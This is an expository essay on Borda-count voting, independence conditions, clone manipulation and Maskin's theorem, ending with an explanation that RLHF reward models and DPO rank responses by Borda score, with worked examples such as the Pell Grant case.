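William MacAskill proposes a Borda count with moral theories as the voters. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its total score is the sum of its scores under all the theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory.

In one example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd will riot and kill several people. She has 35% credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal third. She has 34% credence in a common-sense theory that ranks a retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in a theory that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction last. Following the theory she finds most likely would mean convicting a man she believes is innocent. The Borda rule selects a retrial, which she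 is certain is at least the second-best option.

A retrial also beats each other option head-to-head, so Julia's case doesn't show why she should use Borda rather than a Condorcet method, which selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. To argue for Borda over these methods, MacAskill and colleagues rely on updating consistency, the condition that greater confidence in a theory should not make the decision worse by that theory's standards. In one of their cases, a military commander raises her credence in a theory from 1/16 to 1/4. A well-known Condorcet method then switches from option D to option B, although the theory ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved that all Condorcet methods can fail in this way. Scoring rules always satisfy updating consistency, whatever the spacing between their scores.

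MacAskill and colleagues get equal spacing by adding a cancellation condition, under which all options are equally good choices if every pairwise comparison is evenly balanced. Half credence in A over B over C and half in the reverse order must then produce a three-way tie. Someone might prefer B as the safe choice, but MacAskill and colleagues answer that a decision-maker who is neutral about risk with cardinal values should be neutral here too. That answer is weak because risk neutrality makes B exactly as good as an even gamble between A and C only if B lies halfway between them, and a merely ordinal theory doesn't specify where B lies.

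The philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly objected in 2019 that the Borda rule implicitly treats ordinal theories as cardinal. A defender can reply that the points only count pairwise wins. But in an election, the equality of voters helps justify this count, and a theory, unlike a voter, cannot be treated unfairly. The points also cannot estimate a theory's hidden values if it has none. The reply is even harder to sustain when a person also believes in cardinal theories. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest giving the Borda scores the same variance as the cardinal theories' values and adding everything together. They deny that the scores represent value, but adding them this way trades them off against amounts that do represent value.

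Tarsney's other objection is about what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who sees a runaway train about to kill five people. She can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it.

| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Flick, push, do nothing |
| 30% | Do nothing, then flick and push tied |
| 30% | Do nothing, flick, push |

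Flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40. If the switch can go left or right, with the same result, Sophie has four options, and doing nothing now wins by 60 points to 50.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, called a measure, with the measures adding up to 1. An option's score is the total measure below it minus the total measure above it. If the three original options have a measure of 1/3 each, the two ways of flicking the switch share a measure of 1/3 between them. Flicking scores 16⅔ and doing nothing scores 13⅓, however finely Sophie divides the option of flicking.

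This makes the result independent of how she divides an option, but it still depends on the measures she starts with. If pushing the man has measure $c$, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only when $c$ is greater than 2/7. With measures of 0.4 for doing nothing, 0.4 for flicking and 0.2 for pushing, doing nothing wins by 12 to 6. Sophie's decision would depend on the measure of an option that none of her theories ranks first. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to set these measures without making the answer depend on irrelevant features of the situation. One could base them on moral similarity, so that flicking left and flicking right count as one option, but moral theories disagree about which differences matter.

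Tarsney proposes a rule that uses only pairwise comparisons. It rejects an option if another beats it head-to-head and does at least as well against everything else. Sophie has 60% credence that doing nothing is better than flicking the switch and 60% that it is better than pushing the man, so the rule selects doing nothing under any measure and with any number of switches. The rule is a Condorcet method, but Tarsney argues that MacAskill's objection to such methods loses most of its force against it.

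## How adding or removing an option changes a rank-based result

Sophie's Borda winner changed when one of her options split into two. An election result can also change when a candidate with no chance of winning withdraws. In the five-voter election, three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B wins with 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. If C drops out and nobody's preferences change, A beats B by 3 points to 2.

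With four options, withdrawing one can reverse the order of the other three. Suppose three voters rank the options c, b, a, x from best to worst, two rank them b, a, x, c, and two rank them a, x, c, b.

| Option | Borda score with x | Voters who prefer it to x | Borda score without x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| b | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| c | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| x | 6 | – | – |

Removing x from the ballot changes the order from a, b, c, x to c, b, a. A Borda score counts pairwise wins, so each remaining option loses one point for every voter who preferred it to x. All seven voters preferred a to x, so a loses the most points.

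### The number of options in between

Suppose voter $i$ ranks $k_i$ other options between $x$ and $y$. The voter's ballot then gives the preferred one $1 + k_i$ more points than the other, so

$$\text{Borda}(x) - \text{Borda}(y) = \sum_{i:\, x \succ y} (1 + k_i) \;-\; \sum_{i:\, y \succ x} (1 + k_i)$$

In the five-voter election, A's three supporters rank B directly below A, so each adds one point to A's lead over B. B's two supporters rank C between B and A, so each subtracts two points from that lead. The Borda count therefore treats B's supporters as if they felt twice as strongly as A's. Once C withdraws, every preference between A and B counts equally, and A wins three to two.

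This can happen on many menus at once. With $m$ candidates there are $2^m - (m+1)$ menus of two or more, which is 11 for four candidates. *The Borda dictionary* (Saari, 1990) characterises every combination of Borda rankings that one set of ballots can produce across these menus. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every head-to-head comparison, so its Borda score is above average on any menu that includes it, and it never comes last.

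### Two conditions that people often confuse

Many writers would say that both examples violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a name often used for two different conditions that Peitler and Schlag separate. In their sense, IIA requires that society's ranking of a fixed menu stay the same when people's preferences about options outside the menu change. Menu independence requires that, when everyone's preferences are fixed, removing options from the menu does not change how society ranks the options that remain.

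Arrow stated IIA explicitly. He also assumed menu independence, without naming it, by having society choose from every menu according to a single ranking of all the options. Peitler and Schlag credit Amartya Sen with pointing this out in 1993.

Sen also distinguished two versions of the Borda count, which he called narrow and broad. The narrow rule scores each option by its rank among the options on the menu, while the broad rule scores each option once, by its rank in a fixed wider set, and uses those scores for every menu. If only A and B are available in the five-voter election but the voters also rank C, A wins by 3 points to 2 under the narrow rule, and B wins by 7 to 6 under the broad rule.

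| Rule | Set in which it counts places | IIA | Menu independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow Borda | The current menu | Satisfies | Violates |
| Broad Borda | A fixed wider set | Violates | Satisfies |

The narrow rule satisfies IIA because it never uses preferences about anything off the menu. Both withdrawals above show that it violates menu independence. The broad rule satisfies menu independence because it gives A and B the same scores whatever the menu. But suppose B's two supporters now rank B, A, C. A's broad score rises to 8, B's stays at 7, and A wins. The broad rule therefore violates IIA, since C was never available and nobody changed their ranking of A relative to B.

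A stricter condition, binary IIA, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. It follows from IIA and menu independence together, but not from IIA alone. The narrow rule also violates it, because C's position affects the ranking of A and B whenever all three are on the menu. Peitler and Schlag cite Sen's result that giving up menu independence doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility if binary IIA replaces IIA.

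### Clones and agenda manipulation

In the seven-voter election, every voter ranks x directly below a. The two are clones, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined in 1987 as candidates with no other candidate ranked between them by any voter. He proposed that voting rules should be independent of clones, meaning that adding or removing a clone should not change whether one of the clones wins or whether any particular candidate outside the group wins.

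Plurality voting fails the independence-of-clones test because clones split first-place votes. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) describes the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, in which Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary and then ran as an independent. He and the Republican nominee received 182,442 votes between them, but the Democrat won with 116,677. Entering or withdrawing candidates to change a result is called strategic nomination. Tideman recalled winning a school election this way, by nominating his opponent's best friend.

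Under the Borda count, a party can gain by running clones of its own candidate. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 100 voters, of whom 62 prefer a to b. With two candidates, a wins by 62 points to 38. Then b's party nominates b₂, whom every voter ranks directly below b. With all three candidates running, b wins with 138 points to a's 124.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for a | Points for b | Points for b₂ |
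|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | a, b, b₂ | 124 | 62 | 0 |
| 38 | b, b₂, a | 0 | 76 | 38 |
| Total | | 124 | 138 | 38 |

No majority is safe from this. If $P$ of $N$ voters prefer b to a and the party adds $Q$ inferior clones, each of those $P$ voters gives b a lead of $Q + 1$ points, while each of the others gives a a lead of one point. So b wins when

$$P(Q+1) > N - P$$

If only one voter in 100 prefers b, 99 clones are enough.

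The trick works best when voters agree that the clones are worse than the original. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) shows that if half the voters instead rank the clones in one order and half in the reverse order, each clone scores $s + \frac{n}{2}(k-1)$, where $s$ is the original candidate's score before cloning, $n$ is the number of voters, and $k$ is the number of clones, including the original. With b and b₂, each scores 88 points, and candidate a still wins with 124.

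Opponents can create some of this disagreement deliberately. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) describes a hypothetical election with one Red candidate and two Blue candidates, scored 3, 2 and 1. If 60 Red voters divide their second places equally between the Blue candidates, and all 40 Blue voters put the same Blue candidate first, the Red candidate wins by 220 points to 210. With 54 Red voters and 46 Blue voting the same way, the leading Blue candidate wins by 219 to 208. The Reds then need a second candidate, the Blues respond with a third, and both parties can keep adding candidates indefinitely. Crooked Timber concludes that elections would need to restrict who can stand, which amounts to holding a first round of voting.

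The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (1998) that the strategic use of clones "is not greatly to be feared", but he thought their effect revealed a flaw in the rule. Equal point steps between adjacent ranks impose a "penalty for dissimilarity". Candidate *a* has no near-copy to fill the place below it, so its supporters can put it only one point ahead of *b*, however much they dislike *b*.

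Dummett proposed making the steps unequal. He described two ways to estimate from voters' rankings how dissimilar they find the options, and used the estimates to correct the scores. This correction often, but not always, cancels the effect of an added clone, and Dummett questioned whether a rule should cancel it completely. Like MacAskill's measures, Dummett's correction replaces a count of options with a judgment about how much each option adds.

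How much clones matter in practice depends on how easily people can add them. In an election, it takes some effort to find a second, similar politician who is willing to run. Berker and colleagues point out that near-duplicates are much easier to produce when the options are drafts of a text or language models on a leaderboard, and the same is true of AI responses to a prompt.

Some voting rules, such as the single transferable vote, are independent of clones. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. But in an example from Berker and colleagues, it elects one of two clones although nine of the 12 voters prefer the other. They therefore study a stronger condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to give the same result as choosing first between groups of clones and then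 within the winning group.

### Maskin's case against IIA

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Eric Maskin (2024) defends the Borda count's sensitivity to options ranked between two others. He explains that the best reason for IIA (in its binary form) is that it prevents vote splitting. In his example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Donald Trump over John Kasich over Marco Rubio, 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

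Maskin argues that IIA is stricter than it needs to be to prevent vote splitting. Consider two elections in which 55% of voters rank y, x, z. If the other 45% rank x, z, y, then x wins the Borda count, but if they rank x, y, z, then y wins. Every voter has the same preference between x and y in both elections, so the Borda count violates IIA. But no voter ranks z first in either election, so z does not split the vote. Maskin thinks that z's position gives useful information, because a voter who ranks z between x and y probably sees a larger difference between them than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

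His replacement, modified IIA, lets a rule use this information. It requires society to rank x and y the same way in two elections if each voter ranks x and y in the same order in both elections, with the same number of options between them. The two elections in the previous paragraph don't meet this condition, so the result may change from one to the other.

Maskin's theorem says that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that can rank the options for every possible set of ballots and satisfies modified IIA together with four other conditions:

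- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters makes no difference.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises relative to y on some ballots, x does not fall relative to y in the social ranking, and if they were tied, x moves ahead.
- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.

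Most common voting rules satisfy all of these except modified IIA, so the theorem gives Borda a distinctive justification. Part of the proof shows why the steps between ranks must be equal. Suppose a third of voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x, and a third rank z, x, y. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x only exchanges the three groups' ballots. If society ranked x above y, it would also have to rank y above z and z above x, which is impossible, so the options must tie. Two thirds of the voters put x one place above y, and one third put y two places above x. Under modified IIA, x and y must also tie in any other election with these proportions, so one preference of two places cancels two opposing preferences of one place.

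None of the conditions mentions comparisons between people, but as Maskin notes, such comparisons follow from the conditions together. The theorem shows that a rule meeting these conditions must treat a voter who ranks two options two places apart as having twice as much at stake as a voter who ranks them one place apart. It doesn't show that the first voter actually has twice as much at stake.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and he left open how far the result holds for a finite number. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that with four or more candidates and any finite number of voters, modified IIA, anonymity and neutrality leave only the Borda count, its exact reverse and a rule that declares every option tied. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences eliminates the last two. For three candidates, Gendler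 (2024) had earlier found rules far from Borda that satisfy modified IIA, in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*. Maskin's theorem excludes such rules by requiring ranking consistency.

Maskin says modified IIA still rules out spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly. His framework has a fixed set of candidates, so he treats a candidate who doesn't run as if everybody ranked them last. A candidate is then a spoiler if moving from last place to first on some ballots reverses the order of two others. Such a move never changes how many candidates lie between those two, so no rule that satisfies modified IIA can have spoilers in this sense. The clone b₂ changes the winner by moving from last place into the middle of 38 ballots, which his definition doesn't cover.

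### Whether options in between show intensity

To prove his claim about z, Maskin assumes that a voter's utilities for x, y and z are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if we swap the options' names. Suppose the three utilities are $r > t > s$. Under exchangeability, every assignment of these numbers to the options is equally likely. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is $r - s$. If z is above or below both, the gap is $t - s$ or $r - t$, respectively, and both are smaller than $r - s$. The expected gap between x and y is therefore larger when z lies between them.

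The argument even supports Borda's two-to-one ratio in this case. Because z is equally likely to be above both options or below both, the average gap when z is not in between is

$$\frac{(r - t) + (t - s)}{2} = \frac{r - s}{2}$$

This is exactly half the gap when z is in between, whatever the distribution of utilities. With more than three options, the ratios can differ from Borda's, though often not by much. If four utilities are drawn independently from the exponential distribution, the average gap between options two places apart is about 1.91 times the average gap between neighbours, and for options three places apart it is exactly 3 times.

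Clones break the connection between rank and intensity of preference. Everyone who prefers b to a ranks the clone b₂ between them, and nobody who prefers a to b does. The position of b₂ on a ballot therefore adds no information beyond which of a and b the voter prefers. Yet adding b₂ doubles the weight of every voter who prefers b, whether they care passionately about b or are almost indifferent.

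Maskin answers the worry that real options are not exchangeable by pointing out that a society may adopt a voting rule long before using it, when nobody knows what the options will be and they are all alike from its point of view. This makes the inference correct on average over future elections, but not necessarily a good one from a particular set of ballots. His proof considers one voter at a time, but when all 100 voters rank b and b₂ next to each other, that is strong evidence that the two are near-copies. Using that evidence requires looking at which options lie between a pair being compared, as Dummett's corrections do, whereas modified IIA allows a rule to consider only how many there are.

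The reply also assumes that the voting rule doesn't affect which options are offered. People who know that an election will use the Borda count have a reason to nominate clones, which makes the options less like a random sample. Maskin's defence is strongest when someone with no stake in the result draws the options at random from a wide range. Even without manipulation, a list of six flats might include five from the same building. A buyer who slightly prefers that building could then rank its best flat five places above the one flat elsewhere.

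### Information from outside the menu

Peitler and Schlag accept Maskin's view that IIA excludes relevant information, but they get that information from choices among lotteries. Their argument starts with an example from the economist David Pearce. A planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, while y gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. The planner should clearly choose y, but the children's rankings of x and y don't show this.

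Peitler and Schlag add four options that are conceivable but unavailable. In each of them, one of the first four children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys. The children's preferences among lotteries then show that, for the first four, the difference between x and y is tiny compared with the difference between living and dying. IIA would require the planner to ignore this information.

To see which methods can use the extra options, suppose that the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under y. Suppose also that every child values living with 1,000 toys at 0.999, on a scale where dying is 0 and living with 1,001 toys is 1. Options that a child considers equally good split their Borda points equally.

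| Method | Total for x | Total for y |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score on the menu | 4 | 1 |
| Borda score among all six options | 14 | 5 |
| Utilities scaled from 0 to 1 on the menu | 4 | 1 |
| Utilities scaled from 0 to 1 among all six options | 4 | 4.995 |

Only the last method chooses y. Adding options doesn't help a method that uses only their order. The broad Borda rule uses the same six options as the last method but still chooses x, by a larger margin than the narrow rule. For each of the first four children, three of the added options tie with x, just above y, so losing a single toy puts y 2.5 points below x. For the fifth child, y is directly above x, so death puts x only one point below y.

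Sen's example of an apple challenges menu independence instead. Someone at a dinner table may decline an apple if it is the last one in the basket but take it if there is another. Adding the second apple reverses the person's preference between taking the first apple and taking nothing, which seems reasonable. Peitler and Schlag suggest that society's idea of what is fair might also depend on which options are available.

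They therefore weaken one condition at a time. They call an option comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ between people. So nobody ranks a comparable option above their best option in the set or below their worst. The weaker version of menu independence applies only when the options removed from the menu are comparable. The weaker version of IIA lets society ignore preferences about options outside the menu only if those options are comparable.

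Both theorems assume that society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, respect unanimity and treat people anonymously, and that there are at least $2n + 4$ possible options for $n$ people. If IIA holds in full and menu independence holds in its weaker form, society must follow the version of relative utilitarianism that scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 on the menu. If menu independence holds in full and IIA holds in its weaker form, society must scale them on the set of all possible options instead.

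The proof of the menu version begins with Harsanyi's weighted sum and adds, for each person, an option that person likes best and everyone else likes least. These options differ only in whom they favour, so by symmetry society is indifferent between them, which requires everyone's scaled utility to have the same weight. The added options are comparable to the original menu, so removing them does not affect the result.

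The two rules differ in the same way as Sen's two Borda rules, but neither handles both of the motivating examples. Scaling utilities on the menu wrongly chooses x in Pearce's case and doesn't capture Sen's reason for leaving the last apple. If everyone regards the two apples as interchangeable, the second one extends nobody's range, so adding it cannot change the ranking of the other options. Scaling on all possible options gets Pearce's case right, but someone has to decide which options are possible. In one of Peitler and Schlag's applications, a monopolist sets prices for students and adults, and the possible options are all pairs of prices at or above cost. An election or a choice between public policies has no such natural boundary.

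Both rules resist clones. When b₂ enters the 100-voter election, it becomes the worst option for a's supporters. If it is only slightly worse than b, their scaled utility for b rises from 0 to perhaps 0.02, and b's total rises from 38 to about 39, far below a's 62. But menu scaling is vulnerable to extreme options. Suppose b's party nominates d, a candidate a's supporters consider so bad that b moves halfway up their scale. If b's supporters still like b best and a least, b's total rises to 69 and b wins.

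## Why a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda score

Developers train a reward model by collecting pairwise judgments and finding the scores that make those judgments most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Because each response gets a single score, annotators' conflicting preferences are combined into one ranking. Under ideal conditions, this is the same ranking the Borda count would produce, even though the developers didn't choose a voting rule.

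### The theorem and its proof

Fix one prompt. Let $D$ be the comparison pool, the distribution of responses from which the compared pairs come. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, with a tie counting as half. The Borda score of $y$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the pool:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

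Suppose that training uses unlimited comparisons between independent draws from the pool, and that it can give each response any score at all, whatever the other scores are. If a finite best fit $r$ exists, then for any two responses in the pool

$$r(y) > r(y') \iff B(y) > B(y')$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training minimizes the average loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

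where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. The derivative with respect to one score, $r(y)$, is

$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response in the pool, so

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The left side is how often $y$ beats a random response, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts it will. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, the predicted win rate of a response with score $t$. This function is the same for every response and increases with $t$. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

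The best fit matches each response's overall win rate but can mispredict the win rate within every pair. In the five-voter election, three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit puts B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

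A's two predicted shares add up to 1.2, the same as its two actual shares, but the model predicts that most voters prefer B to A when most actually prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same ballots, with colours in place of candidates, to show that RLHF can favour an option other than the majority's first choice.

A finite best fit doesn't always exist. If some responses beat all the others every time, widening the gap between the two groups' scores always improves the fit, so the scores grow without limit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with any positive penalty on the squared scores, there is exactly one best fit, and it still ranks the responses by Borda score.

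The theorem also applies to DPO if the policy can represent any distribution over responses at each prompt. DPO fits the same loss using $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, and under this condition the score is free to vary for each response. After training, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is therefore larger for responses with higher Borda scores.

### From tournaments to human feedback

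Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the proof to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 estimated the strength of players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All these writers assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. If every pair of players meets equally often, the equation implies that Zermelo's estimates rank the players by number of wins. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009, in an article on Borda voting and Zermelo's method.

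Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to human feedback. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, how tired they are, or which instructions they were following. The result holds even if no annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. For example, every annotator could have a fixed ranking and never make a mistake, so that all the apparent noise is disagreement between annotators.

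Their appendix also shows why the rule is Borda rather than another positional scoring rule. Suppose one annotator ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. They disagree on every pair, as do two annotators who rank A, B, C and C, B, A. With scores of 1, $w$ and 0 for the three places, A gets $2w$ points in the first case and 1 in the second, and B gets the reverse. A method that uses only how often each response wins each pair has the same data in both cases, so it can apply these scores only if $w = 1/2$. The same argument works for any three neighbouring places in a longer ranking, so developers who break rankings into pairs and pool them can only use scores with equal steps between places.

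Because the rule is the Borda count, an annotator can also gain by answering insincerely, as a voter can.

### Order without spacing

The theorem does not determine how far apart the scores are. If annotators' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 0, 3 and 9 for three equally common responses, training recovers those rewards up to an additive constant. On average, the responses win 2%, 48% and nearly 100% of their comparisons with the other two, so their Borda scores are almost evenly spaced even though the second reward gap is twice the first. This happens because win rates, unlike rewards, cannot exceed 100%.

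Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, therefore overstates the connection when it describes DPO as raising the probability of responses in proportion to their Borda scores. The change in odds favors the response with the higher Borda score, but its size isn't proportional to the scores. In the five-voter election, B's Borda score of 7 is 3.5 times C's score of 2. With a fitted reward gap of 1.55, the policy multiplies the odds of B over C by 4.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about five million when $\beta = 0.1$.

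There is one case in which the spacing matches as well. Suppose training adds the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}[r(y)^2]$ to the loss. The condition for the best fit becomes

$$\lambda\, r(y) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = B(y)$$

The Borda score and the predicted win rate both lie between 0 and 1, so no reward can be larger than $1/\lambda$ in size. Under a heavy penalty all rewards are close to zero, where the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(t) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4}$. Averaging the condition over the pool also shows that the mean reward is exactly zero, because predicted and actual win rates both average one half. Substituting the straight line gives

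$$r(y) \approx \frac{B(y) - \tfrac12}{\lambda + \tfrac14}$$

The reward is now an affine function of the Borda score (a multiple of it plus a constant). In the example with rewards of 0, 3 and 9, setting $\lambda = 1$ shrinks the fitted gaps from 3 and 6 to about 0.24 and 0.28, nearly the same proportions as the gaps in Borda score. The approximation also works without a penalty when all the contests are close, because the rewards are then small. This is why the five-voter fit has gaps of 0.31 and 1.24, almost exactly in the Borda proportions of 1 to 4.

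Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces Borda spacing by design. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; z \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed distribution of rival responses. The first term is the policy's average Borda score, with $\mu$ as the comparison pool, so the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{B(y)/\tau}$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the same reward with the reference policy itself as the pool.

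In practice, IPO trains on recorded pairs. For each pair, it computes how far the log-odds of the preferred response over the other have moved from the reference model, and penalizes the squared difference between that movement and a target of $1/(2\tau)$. When annotators disagree about a pair, their targets have opposite signs, and the value that minimizes the loss for that pair alone is $(P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12)/\tau$. A least-squares fit to all the pairs then gives each response a score of $(B(y) - \tfrac12)/\tau$, which depends on the preference probabilities linearly rather than through a logistic curve.

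Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a weakness of DPO. If every recorded judgment favours one response over another, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference model. A difference in Borda scores is always less than 1, so IPO never changes the odds between two responses by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. But IPO also applies the equal-spacing assumption directly to the policy. If the pool contains each response equally often, every step down an annotator's ranking lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whether it leads to a slightly duller answer or a dangerous one.

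### An average of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that shows what a Borda score does to each person's utilities. Let $F_i(u)$ be the share of the pool that person $i$ values below $u$, counting ties as half. With $n$ people,

$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\big(u_i(y)\big)$$

The proof only changes the order of averaging. The Borda score of $y$ is an average over people and over the responses it is compared with. Averaging over those responses first gives the share of the pool that each person would rank below $y$, which is $y$'s percentile for that person, $F_i(u_i(y))$. The Borda score is the average of these percentiles over people, whereas average utility is the average of $u_i(y)$.

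Percentiles can understate large differences in utility. Suppose a person's utilities for the responses in the pool are normally distributed. Improving a response from the mean to one standard deviation above it raises its percentile from 50 to 84. Improving it from two standard deviations above the mean to four, a gain twice as large, raises its percentile only from 97.7 to just under 100. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten doesn't change the percentiles, because the order stays the same. If everyone's utilities were spread evenly over the same range, which is another form of Laplace's assumption, the percentile would be a linear function of utility, and the Borda score would measure average utility exactly.

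This compression limits the influence of any one group. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this could be bad, as in their main example, or good, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### The Pell Grant example

Suppose a company uses customer feedback to train an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Customers judge whether replies should include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The 80% of customers with high incomes would slightly prefer to read something else, while for the other 20% the information may determine whether they can afford college.

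To put numbers on this, let including the information cost each high-income student 1 unit of utility and give each low-income student 20. The average gain is

$$0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$$

Average utility is therefore higher when the reply includes the information. But the shorter reply, which leaves it out, wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores that reply higher by $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the reference model includes the information half the time, the trained policy includes it 20% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 6% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. The comparisons would be identical if low-income students gained only 0.1 units each, and leaving the information out would then be right. Nobody could therefore detect the mistake from the comparisons alone.

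The choice of annotators causes part of the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't represent society's preferences. Sampling more low-income students would help here, but if they really are 20% of the users, even a representative sample gives the wrong answer.

A reward model can rank responses incorrectly even when the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three responses. Response A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the others. Response C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair a majority prefers the response with the higher average. But if a response compared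 with itself counts as a tie, the Borda scores are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the reward model ranks B first. B scores higher than A because 90% of people prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to either alternative.

### When Borda and average utility agree

Each person's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model orders responses by average utility if these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The proof also requires a nonzero probability that the deviations for two responses are nearly equal, which is true of normal and uniform deviations.

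If response A has a higher average than response B, and their deviations have the same distribution, then A is at least as likely as B to beat any third response. A also wins more than half of its direct comparisons with B, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero. A therefore has the higher Borda score.

The Pell Grant example violates the condition because the two replies don't have the same distribution of deviations. If we set everyone's utility without the information to zero, utility with it is slightly negative for most people and very high for a few. Independence is also a strong requirement, because a person who likes short answers will value all of them more than the average person does. Their deviations for two short answers will therefore be similar. The condition fits careless clicking and passing moods much better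 than lasting differences in what people need.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which they knew the true utilities. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 was worth $a$ to everyone. An option $a$ of 0.8 or more was worth $2a$ to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average utility is $a$ for every option, so the best option is 1. The Borda score is $a + 0.1$ below 0.8 and $0.05 + a/2$ from 0.8 upwards, so it falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and option 1 has the same score as option 0.45. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

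### Learning a distribution instead of a score

To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one number. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that annotators prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right)$$

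where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with uncorrelated values and a separate spread for each item. The other version, categorical DPL, divides probability among ten evenly spaced utility values. On the artificial data, DPL correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large variance.

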